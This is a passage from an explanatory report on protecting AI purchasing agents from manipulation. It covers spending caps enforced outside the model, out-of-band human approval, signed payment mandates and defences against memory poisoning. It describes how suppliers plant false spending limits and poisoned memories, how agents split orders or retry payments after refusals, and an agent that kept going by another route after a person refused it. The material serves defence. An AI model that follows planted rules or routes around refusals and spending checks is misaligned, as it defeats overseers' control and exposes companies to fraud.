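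Researchers disagree about whether long conversations are more dangerous in general. On present evidence, they are more dangerous when the extra turns give the attacker something useful, such as a false record, a believable story, a completed honest task or another attempt. None of these studies shows that repetition by itself has much effect. The strongest evidence that length alone has an effect is still Geng and colleagues' finding that models' behaviour shifted more as debates went on, but those debates had no official answer.

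None of these studies tested the same false claim about a spending limit at different speeds. Such an experiment would need a procurement agent with persistent memory and a $10,000 limit stated in its system prompt but not otherwise enforced. One group of attackers would put all their claims and false documents into a single message, a second would spread the same material over one conversation, and a third would spread it over separate sessions across several simulated weeks. All three groups would need the same number of attempts and the same freedom to adapt, and only an order above $10,000 would count as a success. Repeating the last request with the agent's memory erased would show whether stored notes had caused the approval.

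Such an experiment would have to count attackers rather than evaluations, because evaluations from the same attacker are not independent. If 5% of attackers succeeded with one message and 10% succeeded over several weeks, the researchers would need about 430 attackers in each of those groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

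## Spending limits enforced outside the model

An agent that is easy to persuade is much less of a risk if other software enforces the spending limit. An authorisation check compares each requested order with a written policy and does not read the conversation, so it blocks a $12,000 order that exceeds the policy's limit, whatever limit the agent believes it has.

However, the check blocks only the orders its policy forbids. If the policy limits only the value of each order, a supplier who has persuaded the agent could still get it to place fifty orders for $9,900 each. A useful check therefore also has to keep running totals, which are harder to get right than a limit on one order.

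### One order through the check

The agent first requests a purchase in the usual structured form. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that, by then, planning steps, retrieved documents, other agents and arguments written by the model may separate the request from what a person originally asked for. The check examines the outgoing order without reconstructing that history. It requires the amount, the supplier, and how much the agent has already committed.

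The agent must not be able to change the data used by the program that checks its spending. The supplier's identity should come from the company's own register, and the running totals from a ledger that the program keeps. The order amount is harder to protect, because a total that the model enters in a separate field might leave out the delivery charge. It is safer for the program to add up the order lines itself. The program's developer also has to decide whether tax and delivery count towards the limit, which removes one of the ambiguities that someone could exploit by claiming to clarify the limit.

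Take a company that caps its agent at $10,000 per order and $25,000 in any 24 hours, and caps each supplier at $50,000 in any 30 days. The whole rule fits in a few lines:

```
handle one order at a time:
  policy or ledger unavailable             -> refuse
  order number already used                -> refuse
  supplier not approved, or amount <= 0    -> refuse
  amount > 10,000                          -> refer
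  agent_24h_total + amount > 25,000        -> refer
  supplier_30day_total + amount > 50,000   -> refer
  otherwise: reserve the amount            -> allow
```

"Refer" means the order waits for a person to decide. Both totals include money already committed and money reserved for orders in progress. The program refuses orders when it can't read the policy, since otherwise an attacker could remove the limit by making the check crash.

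### Reserving money for orders in progress

The first and last lines of the rule stop simultaneous orders from all passing. Suppose the agent has committed $15,000 today and requests two $10,000 orders at the same moment. Without reservations, the program could check both orders against the same $15,000 total, calculate that each would bring it to exactly the $25,000 limit, and allow both. The day's spending would then be $35,000. With twenty simultaneous $10,000 orders and nothing yet spent, it could reach $200,000. If the program handles one order at a time and reserves the money before checking the next, the first order brings the total to $25,000 and the second goes to a person.

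*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, makes the same distinction for computing resources. A preliminary check can reject work that won't fit, but only a durable reservation holds the quota. Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, applies the idea to money, with this formula for what an agent may still spend:

remaining = total − consumed − reserved

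In Schrock's scheme, a shared store reserves the amount of the order and gives the requester a secret token for that reservation. Just before the order leaves, the store checks again that nobody has withdrawn the agent's authority and that the reservation hasn't expired. It then moves the amount from reserved to consumed. If the software can prove that the order never left, it releases the money. If the connection fails and nobody knows whether the supplier received the order, the amount stays consumed. This sometimes ties up money that the company never spent, but releasing it could let the agent buy twice on the same authority.

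Every program that can spend from the budget has to use the same ledger, because two copies of the check with separate ledgers would each allow the full amount. The document by Schrock, of the company EMILIA Protocol, is an experimental draft and not an adopted standard, so it is better evidence of what a careful design needs than of what companies use.

Sometimes the final price is unknown when the agent places an order, for example because the carrier sets the freight charge later. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, addresses a similar problem with the cost of running models. Its software reserves an upper estimate before each model call, refuses the call if the reservation would exceed the cap, and releases any unused amount afterwards. The cap holds only if the actual cost never exceeds the estimate. A purchasing version would also need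 to stop a supplier from invoicing for more than the agent ordered.

Ordinary programming errors can also break budgets that several agents share. In the agent framework *Concordat* (2026), an agent that hands work to another also hands over part of its own allowance, so the two can't spend the same money. But version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so handing over a negative allowance increased the first agent's own. The developers fixed this in the next version. Testing the model's resistance to persuasion would not have found the error.

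### What the caps allow

In the reported three-week case, each of the ten orders was for nearly $500,000, about fifty times the per-order cap. The external check would refer all ten to a person. An attacker who still controlled what the agent believed would then try splitting large orders into ones below the cap.

| Attempt | Cap that stops it | Most the agent can spend alone in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
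| Ten orders of nearly $500,000 | Per order | $0 |
| Smaller orders from one supplier | Supplier, 30 days | $50,000 |
| Smaller orders from 15 or more suppliers | Agent, 24 hours | About $750,000 |
| The same, with a $100,000 monthly cap for the agent | Agent, 30 days | $100,000 |

The third row comes from 30 days at $25,000 each. In general, for *n* approved suppliers:

most in 30 days = the smallest of (30 × daily cap), (*n* × supplier cap) and (monthly cap)

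At these rates, extracting $5 million would take about eight years through one supplier but only 200 days through many. The company therefore also needs a monthly cap for the agent, because the daily cap alone would let a persuaded agent spend $750,000 in a month without any single order looking large.

The supplier cap is less effective if it is easy to become an approved supplier. An outsider would struggle to control 15 approved companies, but an attacker who could also influence whoever registers suppliers might set up 15 shell companies. The caps should use rolling periods. If the daily total returned to zero at midnight, the agent could spend $25,000 just before and another $25,000 just after. If the company runs five agents, each with a $100,000 monthly cap, they can spend $500,000 a month between them, so the supplier cap should count orders from all of them.

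### Splitting by human buyers

Governments dealt with order splitting long before AI agents could place orders. *Part 13* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation forbids US government buyers to divide a requirement above certain thresholds into smaller purchases merely to use simpler procedures or avoid the rules for larger ones. Whether a split breaks this rule therefore depends partly on the buyer's purpose. A program can't judge purpose, because two $6,000 orders for pumps might be one $12,000 purchase split in two or the result of two breakdowns. A cumulative cap doesn't require that judgment, since it limits the total whatever the reason for the orders.

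Part 13 also includes bulk funding, an older form of cumulative cap. A finance officer reserves a lump sum for a set period, and the buyer commits money against it without requesting funds for each purchase.

An alleged fraud at Intel's Israeli business shows what can happen without a cap on total spending. According to Art of Procurement's *A Procurement Crime at Intel*, an employee and a component supplier allegedly stole about $842,000 in just under a year by keeping each invoice below the $20,000 that the employee could approve alone. That would have taken at least 43 invoices. The case had not reached court when the article appeared. The alleged scheme differs slightly from order splitting because there may have been no single large purchase to divide, but a limit on single invoices fails in the same way.

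The example caps would have helped only modestly here. The alleged thefts averaged about $70,000 a month, so a supplier cap of $50,000 per 30 days would still have allowed about $600,000 over a year. Such caps limit a quick fraud much more than a slow one. A yearly cap for each supplier would help, as would an alert when a supplier's sales rise well above their usual level.

The employee also allegedly reclassified approved hardware purchases as services, for which Intel required less proof of delivery. Intel found the odd categories in an internal audit only after it had laid her off. A spending check for agents would have the same weakness if the agent or the supplier could fill in a field that determines which rules apply.

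An agent might split orders even without an attacker. In the part of Uchibeke's contest replay where the policy allowed no payments, models behind the check requested payments in 4,960 evaluations but made 9,385 refused calls, so the models often tried again after a refusal. A procurement agent instructed to complete every request could respond to a refused $12,000 order by placing two $6,000 orders.

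### The Open Agent Passport

The check in that replay implements the Open Agent Passport, which *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes in full. A passport is a signed record of what an agent may do and how much it may spend. The paper's example allows up to $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 per day.

Before each tool call, the software pauses the agent and confirms that the agent's passport is active and covers this kind of action. It looks up the policy for the action, checks that the agent has the required level of identity verification, and compares the details of the call with each rule in the policy. If any check fails, the software refuses the call and gives a reason. If every check passes, the call goes ahead unless the passport requires approval, in which case the software refers it to a person. The software signs a record of every decision.

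The algorithm refuses a $12,000 order under a $10,000 limit before it reaches the referral step, so a company that wants a person to consider such orders has to arrange that separately. The reference software also did not yet include referral.

Version 1.0 also evaluates each call separately. Uchibeke acknowledges that a series of permitted transfers could exceed a total limit, and says a draft of version 1.1 adds running totals. The version 1.0 rules can't read outside records, so they can't enforce the $25,000 daily cap in the sample passport unless another part of the system supplies the day's total. On this evidence, version 1.0 would stop the ten large orders in the three-week case, but would need a running total from elsewhere in the system to stop fifty smaller ones.

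The specification's status is unclear. The project's introduction, *Open Agent Passport (OAP) v1.0*, has "draft" in its title and a "stable" badge at the bottom. The formal record, *Open Agent Passport (OAP) v1.0.0* (2026), calls it an emerging standard, but the developer wrote that description.

In Uchibeke's live contest, 74.6% of attempts succeeded under a permissive policy, while none of 879 succeeded under a restrictive one. This contrast mostly reflects what the two policies allowed, since the permissive policy let the agent pay anyone and the restrictive one gave it no ability to pay. The later replay is better evidence because its main results come from policies that allowed some payments.

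### Cedar rules and payment sessions

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a similar control as part of AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts agents' requests to tools and checks them against policies written in Cedar, a language for access rules. Security staff can change the rules without changing the agent's code.

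AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* demonstrates this with a refund tool and a rule that permits refunds below $1,000. The gateway allows a $500 refund and blocks one for $2,000. It also blocks anything that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides one that permits it. A company could write the $10,000 purchase limit the same way.

The tutorial also shows that a short rule can miss important cases. The rule checks the amount in the tool call against a $1,000 limit, so a refund of minus $2,000 would pass, and the refund function would have to reject negative amounts itself. The tool also has no currency field, which would matter to a company that buys in both dollars and yen.

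A standard Cedar policy evaluates only the current request. AWS later added temporal policies, which can also consider earlier events, and AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* gives order splitting as one reason for them. According to AWS's documentation, this history covers only a single session. The customer's software generates the session ID, and if it starts a new session each morning, the history restarts too. A 30-day supplier cap would therefore need either a very long session or a separate ledger.

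For agents that pay directly, AWS offers payment sessions with an expiry time and a spending budget. Once the agent has used up the budget, AWS denies further payments. But the budget is optional, according to AWS's *Create a payment session*, so a company can have a session with no cap.

| Control | What it examines | Total it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Open Agent Passport 1.0 | One tool call | None across calls |
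| Standard Cedar policy | One tool call | None |
| AWS temporal policy | A call and its session's history | Within one session |
| AWS payment session | Payments | Within one session, if it has a budget |
| Schrock's draft | Operations under one grant | Across all programs using the grant |

A spending limit in existing purchasing software stops an order before it reaches the supplier. A company card limit stops only the payment, and by then the company may have agreed to buy. In US federal purchasing, for example, Part 13 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation treats an order as an offer, which a supplier can accept by delivering the goods. A card limit is still useful as a second barrier, because it applies even if the agent finds a way to buy without raising an order.

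### Restricting what a supplier's text can influence

An authorisation check examines only the resulting order and does not prevent manipulation of the model. Some research designs intervene earlier by limiting what untrusted text can change.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, divides the work between two models. One reads only the user's request and writes a short program, such as one that gets three quotes for pump parts and orders the cheapest. The other extracts prices from the suppliers' emails but can't use any tools. The software that runs the program labels every value with its source and checks those labels against a policy before each tool call. A supplier's claim that the spending limit has gone up never reaches the first model, and can at most end up as text where the program expected a price.

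CaMeL doesn't stop the supplier from lying about the price. It treats the user's instructions as trusted, so it offers little protection against an employee who wants a higher limit. It would also fail if the planning model read from a memory that a supplier had influenced. CaMeL makes the agent less flexible, since the agent can't easily change its plan in response to what it reads. In its developers' tests, an agent using CaMeL completed somewhat fewer ordinary tasks than an unprotected one.

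Progent, another 2025 design, is closer to a Cedar policy. Developers write rules about which tools an agent may use and with what arguments, and a program checks every call against them. A model can also write rules for a particular task and update them as the task continues. This helps limit each task to the access it needs, but if the model reads a supplier's message while updating the rules, the supplier could influence them. For spending, it would be safer to let the model tighten the rules but never loosen them.

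Uchibeke also cites PCAS, a design that translates a company's policy into rules a program can enforce. It raised compliance from 48% to 93% across leading models. Compliance can fall short of 100% even when a system stops forbidden actions, because it may still fail to do everything the policy requires.

### Where hard limits fail

An enforced limit bounds the loss from a manipulated agent, but it can't show that a permitted purchase is genuine. A false $9,900 invoice from an approved supplier would pass all three caps in the example, much as Dolores Arreola's fake orders stayed within her limit. In the draft, Schrock does not claim that an authorised action is safe or lawful. A company should therefore set each cap at an amount it could afford to lose.

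The limit also has to be switched on and correctly written. AWS's temporal policies have a trial mode in which the gateway records whether it would have allowed each request but blocks nothing. If a company forgets to leave this mode, its logs will look convincing but the limit won't be enforced. AWS also turns off gateway authentication in its refund tutorial to keep the example simple, and tells readers to turn it on in production. Someone who copied the example unchanged into a real system would leave the gateway open to anyone who could reach it.

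Another weakness is that the agent may have a way to pay that bypasses the gateway, which can examine only the requests that pass through it. If the agent can also run code on a machine that holds the payment service's password, it can pay a supplier directly. An agent might also have a purchasing tool and a company card, each with a separate $25,000 daily cap, which would let it spend $50,000 a day. Schrock's draft forbids any alternative path to the same effect, and Uchibeke assumes that the agent's software always calls the check. Neither the rule nor the assumption ensures that a particular company's system works this way, so the company has to list every account, card and password the agent can reach.

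The agent must also be unable to edit the policy, including the supplier register and the ledger, since adding a supplier or erasing yesterday's orders has much the same effect as raising a cap. AWS offers an add-on that lets an AI coding agent set up the payment system, including the payment session that carries the budget. That may be reasonable during installation, but a procurement agent with the same permissions could give itself a new budget whenever the old one ran out. Someone with authority over the limit should have to approve any change to the policy.

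### The cost in legitimate orders

There are few good measurements of how many legitimate orders these limits would block or delay. Uchibeke's replay can't provide one because it included only requests from attacks. Provenance-bound authorisation blocked a few legitimate actions in Fan and colleagues' tests, but that rule concerned sources, not amounts. The delay for each order is small. In Uchibeke's own test, the hosted check took a median of 53 milliseconds, while the agents in the later replay took several seconds or more to respond.

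Caps can also block legitimate orders. An agent that places eight $3,000 orders in a day has spent $24,000, so if a ninth would exceed the daily cap, it has to wait for a person to approve it. An attacker could cause this by getting the agent to use up its cap on permitted but pointless purchases, which would delay the other purchases the company needed that day.

A company can estimate how much review work the caps would create by checking them against last year's orders. If its agent placed 400 orders and the caps would have stopped 12 of them, staff could expect to review about one a month. The same check would show whether the caps were too high. If the agent never spent more than $40,000 in a month, a monthly cap of $100,000 would let an attacker take $60,000 in a month before the cap blocked any order.

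## Approval through a separate channel

An authorisation check can send a $12,000 order to a person for approval, but the result still depends on how the company asks that person. If the agent chooses the approver, describes the order and reports the reply, and wrongly believes its limit is $15,000, it might describe the order as routine or accept approval from someone who has no authority to give it.

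Out-of-band approval is a human decision that comes through a channel neither the agent nor the requester controls. The purchasing system picks the approver from a directory that the agent can't edit and contacts that person by a route the agent can't use, such as a separate approvals app. It also shows the approver the order from its own records, so they don't have to rely on the agent's summary.

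The GSA Office of Inspector General, which investigates fraud involving a US government purchasing agency, gives similar advice to businesses that receive orders from people posing as government buyers. It tells them to call the official on a number from an independent source, because the contact details on a forged order lead to the fraudster.

Asking "are you sure?" in the same conversation is much weaker than approval through a separate channel. If the agent asks a supplier who wants the order, the supplier will say yes. If software asks the model, the model rereads the same context, including any false note about the limit. Confirmation by the real user also did little in the Princeton experiments, because the agent had already filled in the attacker's address. The authorisation check should therefore accept an approval only from the approvals system, never from text in the agent's context,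 where a forged receipt can look genuine.

An approval app is also no longer a separate channel if the agent can read the approver's email and use it to reset her password. Companies that connect an agent to staff mailboxes need to check whether it can do this.

### One order from referral to payment

In the earlier example, the authorisation check puts the order for ten laptops on hold because $12,000 is over the $10,000 limit. From then on, the agent can withdraw the order but can't change it.

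The purchasing system looks up who may approve an order of this size and excludes the employee who asked for the laptops. The directory should already name a deputy for anyone on leave. Otherwise, when an order is urgent and the approver is away, the requester has a good excuse to suggest a substitute.

The approver opens the app herself and sees the items, the total with delivery, the supplier's registered name and its bank account. The screen also shows when that account last changed and how much the company has recently spent with the supplier. The agent's reasons can appear below, marked as the agent's. If she wants to question the supplier, she calls the number in the company's register.

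Human approval of programming agents' actions can fail when approvers see too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A purchasing screen that showed only an order number and a short description would have the same fault. Even a detailed screen can mislead its reader, a risk that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also raises.

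If the approver says yes, the system signs a record of her decision and the check releases the order once. Staff later confirm that ten laptops have arrived. The payment software compares the supplier's invoice with the order and the approval, and someone other than the approver releases the money. If the approver doesn't answer, the order stays on hold, since an attacker could exploit a rule that treated silence as consent.

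A refusal has to cover more than one request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners give agents permission, describes an interviewee who refused several requests, watched the agent carry on by another route, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. After refusing the $12,000 order, the approver should therefore hear about any similar order from the same department in the next few weeks, even one below the limit.

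### Tying approval to amount, payee and account

Suppose the approver has said yes to the laptops, and an email then arrives claiming that the supplier has changed banks. If the system stores her decision only as a mark on the order, a payment to the new account would carry the same mark, even though she approved a payment to the old one.

The approval should cover the exact amount, the payee and the payee's account. The software can calculate a hash of these details, a short code that changes if any of them change, and store it with the signed approval. It then recalculates the hash before payment. If the two hashes differ, the approval is no longer valid and the order goes back to the approver. An approval should also expire if it is unused after, say, a week.

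European payment law has a similar requirement, called dynamic linking, for payments that customers authorise electronically. Under Article 5 of *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the provider must tell the payer the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and any change to either invalidates it. The provider must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering. The Official Journal of the European Union (2018) does not prescribe a technology, but mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures. The FCA's *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication* contains the UK equivalent.

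These rules apply to payment providers, and a company borrowing the principle for its own approvals would need to be stricter in two places. First, Article 5 names the payee but not the account, and a fraudster can keep a real supplier's name while replacing its account number. Second, the code for a batch of payments has to match only the total and the specified payees. One batch might contain thousands of account numbers, according to a question submitted to the European Banking Authority. As the article is worded, a code for $9,000 to one supplier and $3,000 to another would still match if the amounts were swapped, so a company should tie its approval to each line of the batch.

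If the freight charge isn't known yet, the approver can agree to an exact maximum, such as $12,300 including delivery, and any higher amount needs her further approval. Article 5 treats some card payments similarly, with a code specific to the amount the payer has agreed to have blocked.

### Signed mandates for agents' purchases

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies the same principle to purchases by AI agents. It relies mainly on mandates, which are signed records of what a person has authorised. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket of goods, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for it. Both contain a hash of the checkout that the merchant signed, so a mandate for one basket is invalid for another.

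The person gives consent on what AP2 calls a Trusted Surface, a screen that no language model may operate. It resembles the approvals app in the laptop example, except that the agent assembles the mandate's contents and passes them to the screen.

AP2 also allows purchases while the person is away. The person first signs an open mandate, which sets constraints such as a maximum price. The agent later uses its own key to sign a closed mandate for a specific purchase. The merchant and payment companies check that the purchase meets the constraints. The specification recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

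An open mandate works much like an authorisation limit, and the agent drafts it. An agent acting on a false limit of $15,000 could write that figure into the mandate's constraints, and anyone who signed the mandate without noticing the error would authorise the false limit. A company using such mandates should take the figure from its own policy records, not from the agent.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about version 0.2. The signatures protect a transaction's details after signing, but not the catalogues, tool results and messages that shaped those details beforehand. The researchers identified 48 threats and rated eight as high-risk in at least one type of deployment. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they demonstrated those eight on a system they built. Their work shows that someone could manipulate a validly signed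 purchase, but not how often this happens.

Problems can also arise between steps that are each valid. In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical proof tool to look for sequences of events that break the link between an authorisation and its result. They examined AP2 and three other protocols in 86 cases and found 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies. Many problems of this kind come from retries, reusable credentials or several sessions running at once. For the laptop order, this is a reason to make each approval single-use and to record its use before the payment is sent.

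Even a perfect record may not help the buyer after an agent makes an unauthorised purchase. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026), who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, gives the example of an agent that buys a shirt after being told to find one for under $30 but not buy it. The retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service could each hold accurate records that don't settle who should pay. Luitel argues that AP2 would help show what the person had approved, but does not determine who bears the loss or how long companies must keep the evidence. Handling disputes is also outside the scope of AP2's specification.

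A company can use its supplier contracts to partly fill this gap, for example by including a right to cancel any order that lacks a valid approval. That right would do little against a supplier who disappears with the money, so preventing the payment is much more useful than proving later that nobody approved it.

### Changing the authorisation limit

The same procedure can protect the limit itself. A company should treat a change to the limit as a transaction of its own, with a named owner who proposes it and a second person who approves it. The result is an entry that the agent can read but not write. A temporary increase might look like this:

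| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Limit | $15,000 per order, including delivery but not tax |
| Applies to | Laptops and monitors |
| Owner | Head of procurement |
| Second approver | Financial controller |
| Starts | 1 November |
| Ends | 31 January, when the limit returns to $10,000 |

This control targets false clarifications more directly than the others here. When a supplier writes that the limit has gone up, the agent can look up the limit in a single entry that the supplier's message can't change. The authorisation check reads the same entry, so if the agent believes the supplier anyway, the only result is an extra referral.

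The entry also has to specify what the limit covers, as the example does for delivery and tax. If a supplier raises a question that the entry doesn't answer, such as whether a renewal is a new purchase, the agent should send it to the owner. The owner's answer then becomes part of the entry through the same procedure.

Exceptions need similar care. If the company really did allow a $14,000 order for pump parts during a flood, it should record an approval that covers only that order, so that nobody can cite it as a rule for urgent parts in June. The approval should end when the company pays the invoice.

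The start date gives other people time to object. If a fraudster tricks the owner on Monday afternoon and the increase only takes effect on Wednesday, the second approver and the finance team have a day to notice. Reductions shouldn't have to wait. Kossmann told Help Net Security that companies must be able to pause an agent or revoke its authority immediately, and he recommended expiry conditions on its permissions. One person could safely lower a limit alone, because a mistake would only send more orders for review.

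The people who set up the agent should not be able to raise its limit alone. In The Daily Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority*, Dean Quiambao, a partner at the accounting firm Armanino, makes a similar point about agents that prepare accounts. He wants companies to control who can change an agent's behaviour, and to separate the employees who configure it from those who approve its results.

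### Separation of duties

Quiambao applies an old accounting principle called separation of duties, under which no one person can carry out every step of a transaction. In purchasing, one person registers the supplier, another approves the order and a third releases the payment. Arreola's fraud at Los Alamos succeeded partly because she could influence nearly all of these steps.

A company can lose this separation unintentionally by giving one agent broad access. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (2026) warns that giving one AI access to email, purchasing, accounting and payment systems can make financial controls developed over decades depend on a single identity. Someone who misled such an agent could have it register a shell company, approve an order from that company and pay the bill.

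Splitting the work between three agents helps only if they can fail separately. If each has a 10% chance of accepting a false claim and their mistakes are independent, all three will accept it only once in a thousand attempts. If they run on the same model and read the same notes, the chance that all three accept it could be close to 10%. At least one step therefore needs a person, or a fixed program with its own data, and each agent needs a separate login that gives access only to its own step. Changing a supplier's bank account should count as creating a supplier, because both determine where the money goes.

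Some products already keep a person at one of these steps. Microsoft's Payables Agent reads supplier invoices and matches them with the company's records, but a person authorises the payment. ITWeb's *Keeping the human in the finance loop* discusses whether that approval will become a real control or a formality.

### When people approve by habit

Evidence from programming suggests that approval can easily become a formality. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who used a programming agent that asked permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

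Anthropic ran this study to support an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so the company had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a mistake would have no consequences for them. An accountant approving $12,000 in her own name would probably take more care. But the decline within a session is harder to explain by the artificial setting alone, and people who approve purchases also see a long run of harmless requests.

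Anthropic also found that ordinary users approved 97% of individual permission requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Perhaps people pay more attention to a complete proposal, although a plan also contains more to disagree with. The difference somewhat supports showing an approver the whole purchase at once instead of asking her to confirm each step.

A study of real work, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller change. It followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The reviewers approved 30.1% of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second, and by the end they wrote 22% fewer comments per review. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient. The agents may have improved, however, which would justify some of the extra trust. The study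 could not rule this out because it had no direct measure of code quality.

### Delay

Approval also makes an agent less useful by slowing it down. In the same study, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because work was queuing. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted its automatic checks completed about 25% more code submissions, though the keenest users may have adopted them first.

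The delay to a purchasing department depends mainly on how many orders it refers for approval. If 12 of 400 orders a year each wait 13.5 hours, the average delay across all orders is about 24 minutes. If every order waits, the agent saves staff some typing but hardly speeds up purchasing. Even a rare delay can be expensive when a factory has stopped because it lacks a part, so a company needs approvers who can respond quickly and deputies who can act for them.

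### The Arup fraud

Even an attentive approver may be deceived. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. It said that he had to carry out a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post. He then joined a video conference with deepfakes (AI-generated imitations) of the chief financial officer and other colleagues.

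Fortune (2024) reports that the employee put aside his initial suspicions and transferred $25.6 million to five bank accounts in 15 transactions over about a week. He discovered the fraud when he checked with the head office in the UK.

The fraudsters had arranged the video call that appeared to be confirmation through a second channel. An approver therefore has to start the contact, using details from the company's directory. The employee's call to head office exposed the fraud, and would probably have prevented it if made before the payments. A second approver who had not been on the video call would have given the company another chance to stop them.

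Arup is an unusually large example of a common problem. IC3, the FBI's centre for reporting internet crime, recorded $3 billion in losses in 2025 from business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a trusted colleague or supplier. Human approvers can therefore be deceived too, but requiring their approval still makes the attack harder. A supplier who has spent three weeks misleading an agent must also mislead a person who hasn't read those messages and sees different information.

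### Choosing which orders to refer

The company has to work out how many orders its approvers can examine properly. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews and then becomes less reliable with each further review. For a reviewer with a capacity of 50 reviews, the safest policy referred 72% of actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, while referring every action let 39% through.

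Turan points out that this pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that nobody has yet fitted the curve to real people. The test set was 125 programming actions, many of them deliberately difficult, so the percentages mean little for purchasing. Experiments with human reviewers do make it plausible that reviewers tire. A long queue also helps an attacker. In the same simulation, when the policy sent most routine work to reviewers, 50 harmless actions were enough to give a malicious one a 40% chance of approval.

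A rough calculation can give a starting point for the threshold. Reviewing an order is worthwhile when the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds its cost:

smallest amount worth reviewing = cost of a review / (chance the order is false × chance the reviewer notices)

Suppose a review costs $40 in staff time and delay, one order in 200 is false, and the reviewer would notice 80% of false orders. The smallest order worth reviewing is then $40 / (0.005 × 0.8), or $10,000. If the reviewer noticed only 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment, the figure would rise to about $59,000. Better approval screens and shorter queues therefore make it worthwhile to review smaller orders.

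These inputs are invented, and a real company would struggle to estimate how many of its orders are false. The calculation also assumes that fraud is equally likely at every order size, but an attacker who learns the threshold will stay just below it. Spending caps limit what such an attacker can take, and reviewing a few small orders at random would give the company a chance of catching the fraud.

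A first order from a new supplier and a payment to a recently changed account are good candidates for referral whatever their size, because money sent to the wrong account may be hard to recover. In PYMNTS's *Tungsten Automation Says Scale Will Keep Humans in the Payment Loop*, an executive at the invoice software company recommends a similar approach, in which routine payments go through automatically and people review large amounts, unusual locations and other exceptions.

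According to the Singapore Consensus, Microsoft has argued that people should see only higher-impact or uncertain actions. For purchasing, "uncertain" needs a definition that doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, since a misled agent may show no doubt. The rule for referring purchases to a person should use facts from the purchasing system, such as the purchase amount and the age of the supplier's account.

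## Protecting stored policy and detecting drift

A spending cap or an attentive approver can stop a misled agent's order, but the false limit stays in the agent's memory. The agent may keep quoting $15,000 to staff or pass the figure to another agent. A company therefore also has to control what its agent stores, detect changes to the limit the agent believes it has, and be able to undo them.

The safeguards below act at different stages to stop a false statement in the agent's memory from affecting an order, and most of them also prevent some useful learning.

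| Safeguard | Stage it interrupts | Useful learning it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep policy in a separate store that the agent can't edit | Consolidation | Genuine rule changes that arrive by email |
| Record the source of every note | Action, if software uses the record | None, unless the agent then ignores outsiders |
| Let only the limit's owner create rules about it | Consolidation | General lessons from suppliers' accounts |
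| Expire old notes | Retrieval | Rare facts, such as a yearly shortage |
| Keep a separate memory for each supplier or user | Retrieval | Comparisons between suppliers |
| Reload the official limit before each decision | Action | Almost none |

If policy is stored separately from experience, the agent can learn that a supplier delivers late but can't learn a new spending limit. The policy store has to cover more than notes because, according to OWASP, the malicious content in the Claude Code case also reached the agent's hooks, scripts that can affect every interaction.

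*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) recommends narrowly defining what an agent may store, so that suppliers cannot create rules. A purchasing agent's notes could have fields for price, delivery time and defects, but none for approval. *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026) offers some support for this. Attacks designed for one kind of memory kept 81.0% of their effect when the researchers moved them to free-text summaries, but less when they moved them to memories with fixed fields and type checks. However, fixed fields leave no place for an unexpected but useful fact.

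Expiry dates on stored notes work badly against a patient supplier, who could keep a claim new by repeating it every week. Schneider (2026), in *Memory poisoning in AI agents*, recommends giving older memories less weight but warns that an attacker could exploit this by planting fresh ones. The expiry period should therefore run from the last time a trusted source confirmed the note, however often others have repeated it.

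Removing old notes doesn't necessarily make an agent worse at its job. *MemGuard* (2026) describes a system that labels memories by how well they have worked and retires stale or conflicting ones. It beat the strongest earlier memory method in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by 2.4 to 3.5 points on programming and command-line tasks and by more on web tasks. But retiring memories was only one of several changes, and none of the tests involved an attacker.

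Keeping a separate memory for each supplier stops one supplier's claim from affecting orders from another. It doesn't stop a supplier from raising the limit on its own orders, which is probably what it wants. The separation also has to cover every store the agent can search. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) removed the tool that an agent used to read its memory. GPT-4.1-mini then never followed the planted rule in 95 trials, but GPT-5.1 found the rule through a document search and followed it 74 times. When the tool stayed in place but returned nothing, neither model searched the documents.

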